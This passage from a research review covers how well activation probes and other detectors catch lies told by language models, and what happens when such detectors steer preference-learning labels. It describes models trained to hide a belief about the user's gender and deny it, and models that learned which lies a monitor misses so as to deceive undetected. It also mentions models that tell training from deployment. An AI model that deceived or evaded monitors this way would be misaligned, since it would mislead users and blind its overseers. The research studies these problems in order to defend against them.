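Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. For each model, they used trivia questions that it answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then gave the model one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty or one of 64 encouraging lies. They report balanced accuracy, the average of q and 1 − r, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random.

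The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 on these prompted lies. Its accuracy ranged from 0.64 on a small Qwen model to 0.95 on several larger models. All the detectors tended to work better on more capable models. But according to Cooney and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025 that probes of this type did poorly on its Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A lie that a model is prompted to tell may have little in common with one it tells because of its training. To study lies that come from training, researchers train models to misbehave in a known way. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. The researchers therefore trained 13 models of their own, using two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models.

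One of these models acts as if the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. If the user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. It also writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this. Models of this type used the gender they had learned in 60% to 78% of new tasks where it was relevant, which suggests they learned more than a fixed denial.

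The table compares three detectors on the two kinds of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to the question of whether it has just lied. The third detector uses how likely the model was to give each answer to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
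|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.85 means that q exceeds r by 0.70. At 0.52, q exceeds r by 0.04, less than the 0.12 that Belot and van de Ven's untrained buyers achieved in the card game.

The Goldowsky-Dill probe still scored a trained lie above an honest reply three times in four, so its threshold was part of the problem. A threshold fitted to these lies would work better, but a developer would first need examples of them.

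The two probes failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to make a model keep the user's gender secret, the Goldowsky-Dill probe was still no better than chance, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie whether it was prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably made the lie harder for it to detect.

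Another language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But it had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to verify the lies, removing any reply whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. This method might do much worse with a model that kept such beliefs out of its reasoning.

### What the probes respond to

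A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions may detect something that accompanies lying in its training data, rather than lying itself. To test this, von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 replies from three models. Each model answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and in one of 15 roles, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a conspiracy theorist.

Most probes could distinguish the true replies from the false ones, but every false reply came from a model playing a role, so the instructions alone were enough to tell them apart. The researchers then placed both replies after the same role-play instruction. In another test, they asked for the answer to a sum, such as 7 + 6, in square brackets. They compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

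| Probe | Each reply after its own instruction | Both after the role-play instruction | Correct answer breaks the formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest and deceptive instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play stories | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The low scores in the middle column may have another explanation. A flat-earther who says that the Earth is round contradicts his own beliefs, so a probe that detected insincerity within the role would also do badly on this test. That explanation fits the formatting test less well, because no role requires the model to believe that 7 + 6 is 11. An AUROC of 0.17 means that the probe scored the correct answer as more suspicious than the wrong one in 83% of comparisons, so it seems to react to disobedience.

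Natarajan and colleagues found a similar false alarm. They told a model to protect Boeing's reputation and asked it whether the company had known about software problems on the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the model's truthful reply as deceptive. They suggest the probe may flag honest replies when the model's role calls for a lie.

von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple facts, including cases where the model had to break an instruction in order to answer correctly. This prevented it from using obedience as a sign of honesty. Its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove that problem. Its 0.98 on the role-play test is better evidence, but only for short, single replies from models with at most 70 billion parameters. There may also be other misleading cues. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe passed the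 formatting test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but scored 0.17 on the role-play test.

The hardest test for a probe is telling a lie from an honest reply with the same words. Al Zami and colleagues collected 190 cases in which Llama 3.3 70B replied "I do not know the answer," 78 of which were lies. A standard probe distinguished the lies from the honest replies with an AUROC of 0.78, while nearly all randomly chosen directions in the activations scored 0.73 or lower. The activations may therefore contain information that the words don't. But the lies and the honest replies answered different questions, which could also explain the probe's score.

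### From one kind of lie to another

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho varied what an auditor could see and how many examples the auditor had. They trained small neural networks to detect lies by four models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had instructions either to be truthful or to deceive.

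Access to the model's activations improved detection more than extra examples did. With only the text of replies and their word probabilities, 3,000 examples gave an average AUROC of 0.90. With one layer of activations, 100 examples gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. Most of the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, and adding other layers helped little.

These figures are for new examples of the same kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues also tested the detectors on three other kinds of lie, in which models denied knowledge, chose wrong answers to hazardous questions or misdescribed themselves. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For wrong answers to hazardous questions, it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral.

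Beyond about 560 training examples, the detectors often kept improving on the familiar lies but got worse on the new ones. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors were learning details specific to the training lies, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

Natarajan and colleagues found the same unevenness on Gemma 2 9B, where a single probe's AUROC ranged from 0.37 to 0.98 across ten datasets. Probes trained separately on each dataset scored at least 0.99 on nine of them. The activations therefore usually contained enough information to detect lies, but it was hard to know in advance which pattern to look for.

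They also trained probes for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Choosing the best one for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.80, but they chose after seeing the results. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached only 0.72. A developer who knows which kind of lie to expect might do better with a specialised probe. In tests on artificial examples of each kind, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 kinds.

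A detector can have a high average score across several kinds of lie and still do poorly on one of them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector for Llama 3.3 70B with an overall AUROC of 0.98 on a test that combined instructed and spontaneous deception. The detector caught deception almost perfectly when the model had been told to deceive, but could barely distinguish spontaneous deception from honesty.

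### What an unflagged denial is worth

Al Zami and colleagues give the clearest figures for q at a fixed r. They reset the threshold for each dataset so that the detector flagged exactly 1% of that dataset's honest replies. On Llama 3.3 70B, a standard probe then caught 32% of lies on average. None of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% on any of four models. To set the threshold this way, a developer would need honest replies from the setting where the detector is used. Where lies are rare, most flags would still be false.

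Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a model with such a goal would always deny it. The model denies having one, and the probe doesn't flag the denial. If r is 1% and the balanced accuracy is 0.85, q is 0.71, and the chance that the denial is true rises to 77%. With the balanced accuracy of 0.52 that the Goldowsky-Dill probe scored on trained lies, q is 0.05 and the chance rises only to 51%. To be 95% sure that the denial is true, the developer would need a q of about 0.95 for that particular lie.

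Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs, though they may still be useful alongside other evidence. Better probes alone wouldn't solve the problem of measuring q, because researchers have to show that the model believed otherwise before they can include a lie in a test. They can therefore test a probe only on lies that some other method has already exposed. If those lies are also easier for probes to detect, the measured q will be too high for the lies that other methods miss, which matter most.

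## Training language models on labels chosen with a lie detector

Developers can also use a probe while training a model. In preference learning, a common training method, people compare pairs of replies and the model learns to write the kind they choose. If they can't recognise a plausible lie, they may prefer it to an unwelcome truth, which teaches the model to lie. Labellers who check the facts would choose better, but they cost more. Cundy and Gleave tested a compromise in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), where a lie detector decides which replies the careful labellers see. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, repeated the test with much larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026).

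### Who labels what

Both papers use a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, the model is the assistant for a smartphone app, and an internal log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive reply denies it.

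Training then has four steps.

1. The researchers train a probe on about 5% of the examples, using the correct answers about which reply is deceptive.
2. The probe scores every reply in the remaining examples. A careful labeller judges the flagged replies, and a cheaper labeller, who prefers plausible lies, judges the rest.
3. The researchers train the model on the replies that win these comparisons. They also train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies would win.
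4. The first model writes new replies, and training reinforces those that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the version produced in step 3.

The probe affects only the comparisons in step 2, so the model never trains directly on the probe's scores.

The labellers are simulated. A truthful reply is worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 points and a flagged lie −1. A reply worth a points beats one worth b points with probability

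eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time, and a flagged lie beats it 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give 5% for flagged lies, but their points imply 12%, which is the figure in the later paper.)

### How much lying remained

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested each trained model on 200 new prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated whether each reply was deceptive, including by leaving out important facts. A reply counted as undetected deception if GPT-4o rated it deceptive but the probe gave it less than a 99.9% chance of being a lie.

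The researchers tested every model with this threshold, whatever threshold they had used in training. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, it caught about 80% of lies. Catching 99% requires a lower threshold, so a detector set that way in training would probably have flagged some of the lies that count as undetected in the test.

Among Meta's Llama 3 models trained with a detection rate of q = 0.99, undetected deception fell from 34% of replies for the model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for the one with 405 billion. The largest model had only one training run at each detection rate, but the downward trend holds without it when q is at least 0.8. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models showed a similar but noisier trend.

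Deception fell substantially only when q was about 0.9 or higher. Training with q = 0.7 raised the share of the 8-billion-parameter model's replies that GPT-4o classified as deceptive from 30% to 74%.

Larger models were also more honest before any of this training. GPT-4o called about 80% of replies from the smallest models deceptive, but fewer than 20% from the largest. Small models often make up facts, and the judge counts this as deception even if the model doesn't know the facts are false. Some of the 34% may therefore be mistakes rather than lies.

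The results also depend on the judge's instructions. With Cundy and Gleave's instructions, GPT-4o classified 57.5% of the same 8-billion-parameter model's replies as deceptive, compared with 74% with the newer instructions. A person who read the 33 replies on which the two versions disagreed found 28 of them deceptive, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth. In a separate check of 50 replies from the dataset, the newer judge's labels matched a person's 86% of the time.

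### When lying should stop paying

Suppose that every lie has the same chance, q, of being flagged, and that nothing in a lie reveals whether the detector will miss it. The chance that a lie beats the truth is then

0.73(1 − q) + 0.12q.

This falls below one half when q exceeds about 0.38. Above that rate, a reward model that couldn't distinguish missed lies from flagged ones would score the truth higher.

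Calculating from the points gives a similar answer. A lie earns 2 − 3q on average and the truth earns 1, so lying earns more only when q is below 1/3. The calculation is the same as for the online marketplace, with a gain of 1 from lying, a fine of 3 and no false alarms. Cundy and Gleave use the same formula for a model that can't fool the detector.

In practice, models kept lying at much higher detection rates. Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In GRPO, the model writes several replies to each prompt and training reinforces the ones that score best. In DPO, it learns only from the fixed pairs in the dataset. The table compares their results for an 8-billion-parameter model with the fixed-rate calculation. (The stronger reward model learned from each reply's points, which differ for missed and flagged lies, instead of from which replies had won.)

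| Training method | Detection rate q | Lie beats truth, if misses are random | Replies that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.57 | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO, stronger reward model | 0.70 | 30% | about 90% |
| DPO | 0.82 | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO, stronger reward model | 0.88 | 19% | about 25% |
| GRPO | 0.95 | 15% | 8% |

In every row, a lie picked at random would usually lose to the truth. A model trained to win comparisons should therefore have been honest throughout, but in the first two rows it nearly always lied.

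### Misses that a model can learn

The most likely explanation is that the detector's misses aren't random. A probe always gives the same score to a given prompt and reply, so if it misses a lie once, it will miss that lie every time.

Suppose a dealer knows ten ways to lie about a gearbox, and a detector always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth. He has a 90% chance of being caught if he picks one at random, but no chance once he learns from experience to use only the tenth. Improving the detector so that it catches nine of the lies instead of five would not deter him if he still found the one it misses, although it would give him fewer chances to find a lie that works.

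The models' lies after training support this explanation. After one model was trained with a detector with q = 0.57, 93% of its replies were lies, but nearly all its replies scored below the threshold used in training. If misses were random, the detector would have flagged about 57% of those lies. Training a model against a monitor can therefore produce deception that the monitor doesn't detect.

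At a detection rate of about 60%, the stronger reward model correctly identified about 70% of the missed lies and 80% of the flagged ones. If nothing distinguished the two groups, these figures could total at most 100%. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that models lied undetected more often when their reward model scored missed lies higher relative to the truth.

The difference between GRPO and DPO supports the same conclusion. Both used the same labels, but DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a model trained with DPO had little chance to learn which lies succeed, because it never tried out its own replies. This comparison is less direct, since the two methods differ in other ways and GRPO usually trains models more effectively.

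A detection rate (q) of 0.9 or more helps partly because the reward model has fewer missed lies to learn from. In Cundy and Gleave's 58,500 training pairs, a detector misses about 23,400 lies at q = 0.6, 5,850 at q = 0.9 and 585 at q = 0.99. As q rose from 0.70 to 0.88, the share of missed lies that the stronger reward model recognised fell from about 55% to 35%.

Cundy and Gleave doubt that this alone explains the drop in lying from about 90% to 25% over the same range. But training could magnify the effect because it pushes the model towards whichever reply scores highest, so a small change in the scores could switch most replies from lies to the truth. Neither paper isolates this effect.

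The detection rate at which models become honest depends on the penalty for drifting. With q at about 0.7, Cundy and Gleave could bring lying close to zero by strengthening the penalty, but a very weak penalty left about 90% of replies both deceptive and undetected. At q = 0.9, the penalty made much less difference.

The model's honesty before step 4 also matters, because the penalty keeps the model close to that starting point. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that how much a model deceived at the start and the reward model's preference for missed lies each predicted how much it deceived after training. In 12 of 14 groups of runs, they couldn't show that one mattered more than the other.

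Larger models may have done better because they started out more honest. At detection rates up to 0.8, larger reward models more strongly preferred lies the detector missed, which should have led to more lying, but the greater initial honesty seems to have more than offset this. The evidence is a correlation across runs, so something else that changes with model size may be responsible.

### Training without the careful labeller

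Even with a good detector, the careful labeller has many replies to check. For example, if half of 120,000 replies are lies, a detector with q = 0.8 and a false alarm rate of r = 0.01 flags 48,600 replies for the labeller. Another version of the protocol avoids this work by giving every flagged reply −1 without review, even if the reply is true.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in deception with this version. When the detection rate q was 0.9 or above, both versions left roughly 10% to 20% of replies deceptive and undetected. At lower detection rates, the cheaper version's results varied a lot between runs.

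The two versions treat a reply differently only if it is true but flagged, and such replies were rare in the main tests. But the cheaper version also worked with a detector that flagged about half of all true replies. This may be because honesty still earns more points than lying. With q = 0.99 and r = 0.5, an honest reply earns 0 points on average, which is less than before but more than the −0.97 for a lie.

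In general, the fixed-rate calculation favors honesty in the cheaper version if

3q − 2r > 1.

This calculation is no more reliable than the earlier one if the model can learn which lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave saw more lying in this version when q rose above 0.9, and suggested that false alarms might reveal more about how the detector worked. Later experiments did not reproduce the increase.

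### False alarms on unfamiliar replies

In the main experiments, the researchers trained and used the detector on the same kind of example. With q = 0.9, it flagged fewer than 3% of true replies from any model with more than 1 billion parameters. False alarms became much more common when the detector's training examples didn't match the examples it was used on.

The replies in the dataset came from other AI systems. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on those replies and used it on replies written by the 8-billion-parameter model itself. At high detection rates, it flagged more than half of the true replies. The researchers also tried detectors trained on MASK, a separate dataset whose prompts pressure a model to deny facts. With q = 0.9, these detectors flagged more than 30% of true replies on Qwen models, though they did better on Llama.

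This mismatch mainly increased the labelling work needed for training. Models trained with the MASK detectors deceived about as often as those trained with the original detector, at least when q was high and the models were large. But if 1,000 of 10,000 replies are lies and q = 0.9, the careful labeller has to check 1,170 replies when r = 0.03 and 3,600 when r = 0.3. Three in four of those 3,600 replies are true.

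### Lies that nobody asked for

Most of the lies in these experiments were written on instruction. AI systems wrote the dataset's deceptive replies on request, and when Hollinsworth and colleagues had the models write their own replies, they usually told them to be deceptive. Some models' replies were deceptive without any such instruction, and as the last section mentioned, the detector could barely tell these spontaneous lies from honest replies.

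On the test examples, the 8-billion-parameter model produced 271 of these spontaneous lies, and the detector flagged 9% of them. The 70-billion-parameter model produced 122, and the detector flagged 2%.

The larger model's 122 spontaneous lies were part of a set of 2,928 lies. If the detector had caught every instructed lie and only 2% of the spontaneous ones, it would still have caught about 96% of the full set.

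Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. Many misled by omission, euphemism or selective emphasis, and some stated the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply did. In one example, a religious leader asks whether donation shipments are safe, and the model has information that explosives got through the checks. Both replies praise the system and then mention the explosives, and the one labelled truthful also says that every shipment arrived without incident.

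With labels like these, a low detection rate partly reflects disagreement about what counts as deception. The low rate is still a serious limitation, because a cheap labeller is more likely to need help spotting a subtle omission than an outright denial. The high detection rates in the main experiments are mostly for lies that directly contradict the facts the model was given.

### Do the economic models apply?

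Neither paper was designed to test the economic models in the earlier sections, so the comparison below is an inference from their results. In training, the language model is the sender and the labellers are the receivers. In deployment, the receiver is a user or developer who has to decide whether to believe a reply. Four assumptions in the economic models fit training and deployment differently.

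The assumption that both sides know the detection rate, q, is roughly true in training. The researchers know which replies are lies, so they can measure q and adjust it. The model doesn't need to be given q, because its rewards already depend on what the detector catches. In deployment, the developer doesn't know which replies are lies and can only estimate q from other data.

Such an estimate can be far off. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents using tools. A probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 57% of the records containing falsification with a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms and only 19% with one that allowed 1%. A slightly different threshold could therefore change q by a factor of three.

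Testing a detector on familiar lies doesn't show how well it will work on unfamiliar ones. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained detectors on lies told by open-source models. On unfamiliar cases, these detectors did only slightly better than language models given only written instructions for spotting lies, and larger models given such instructions often did better than the detectors.

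The assumption that every lie is equally likely to be caught fails in both training and deployment. In training, the model can learn which lies the detector misses. In deployment, the probability of detection, q, depends on the kind of lie, as the results for spontaneous lies show. The closest economic models are those in which larger lies are easier to catch, since an omission may resemble a small exaggeration. But which lies the detector misses may have nothing to do with their size.

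When a sender learns from experience, the detection rate of the lie he ends up telling matters more for deterrence than the average rate, q. If even one useful lie almost always escapes detection, a high q may do little to deter him. The models in these experiments got around the detector by avoiding flags. Min and Ederer's committed dealer could also neutralise a detector, but by choosing labels so that buyers learned nothing new from a flag.

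In the economic models, the sender commits to a policy. A language model can't do this during training, because each update changes how it replies. The labellers, however, follow a fixed rule. They keep preferring unflagged lies even when nearly all the unflagged replies are lies, whereas the buyers in the economic models would become suspicious.

This helps explain why better detection reduced lying here, whereas Min and Ederer's dealer lied more when detection improved. He had limited his lying only to keep the buyers' trust. A language model in training doesn't have that incentive, because the labellers' trust never changes. It also loses points when it is flagged. It is more like the dealer who loses the profit on three sales whenever he is flagged, and who stops lying once detection is good enough.

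A deployed model comes closer to commitment because its weights, which determine how likely it is to give each reply to each prompt, are fixed until the developer updates them. Unlike a car dealer, it can't abandon this policy when lying would be to its advantage. But Min and Ederer also assume that buyers know the policy. Nobody publishes how often a language model lies about each subject, so users can't work out how much to trust an unflagged reply.

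In the economic models, the sender's aims are fixed. Training is meant to change how a language model behaves, and it may also change what the model is trying to achieve. If it does, a detector could do more than deter lies and help produce a model that doesn't try to deceive even when nobody is checking. But training could also produce a model that is honest only in situations like those in which the detector was used.

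The two models could behave identically in training and differently afterwards. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes evidence that models can use cues such as the developer's instructions to tell training from deployment. It also describes models that performed well in training and then pursued unintended goals when conditions changed. The experiments here can't show whether the two models would differ after training, because the researchers tested them on new prompts from the same dataset.

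In the economic models, a car owner who is honest only because of a detector starts lying once it is switched off. A deployed language model may stay honest without a detector, because rewards no longer change its weights. For the same reason, leaving the detector on won't by itself correct a model that has started to lie. The detector's flags can still warn the developer, but they deter the model only if it anticipates the developer's response.
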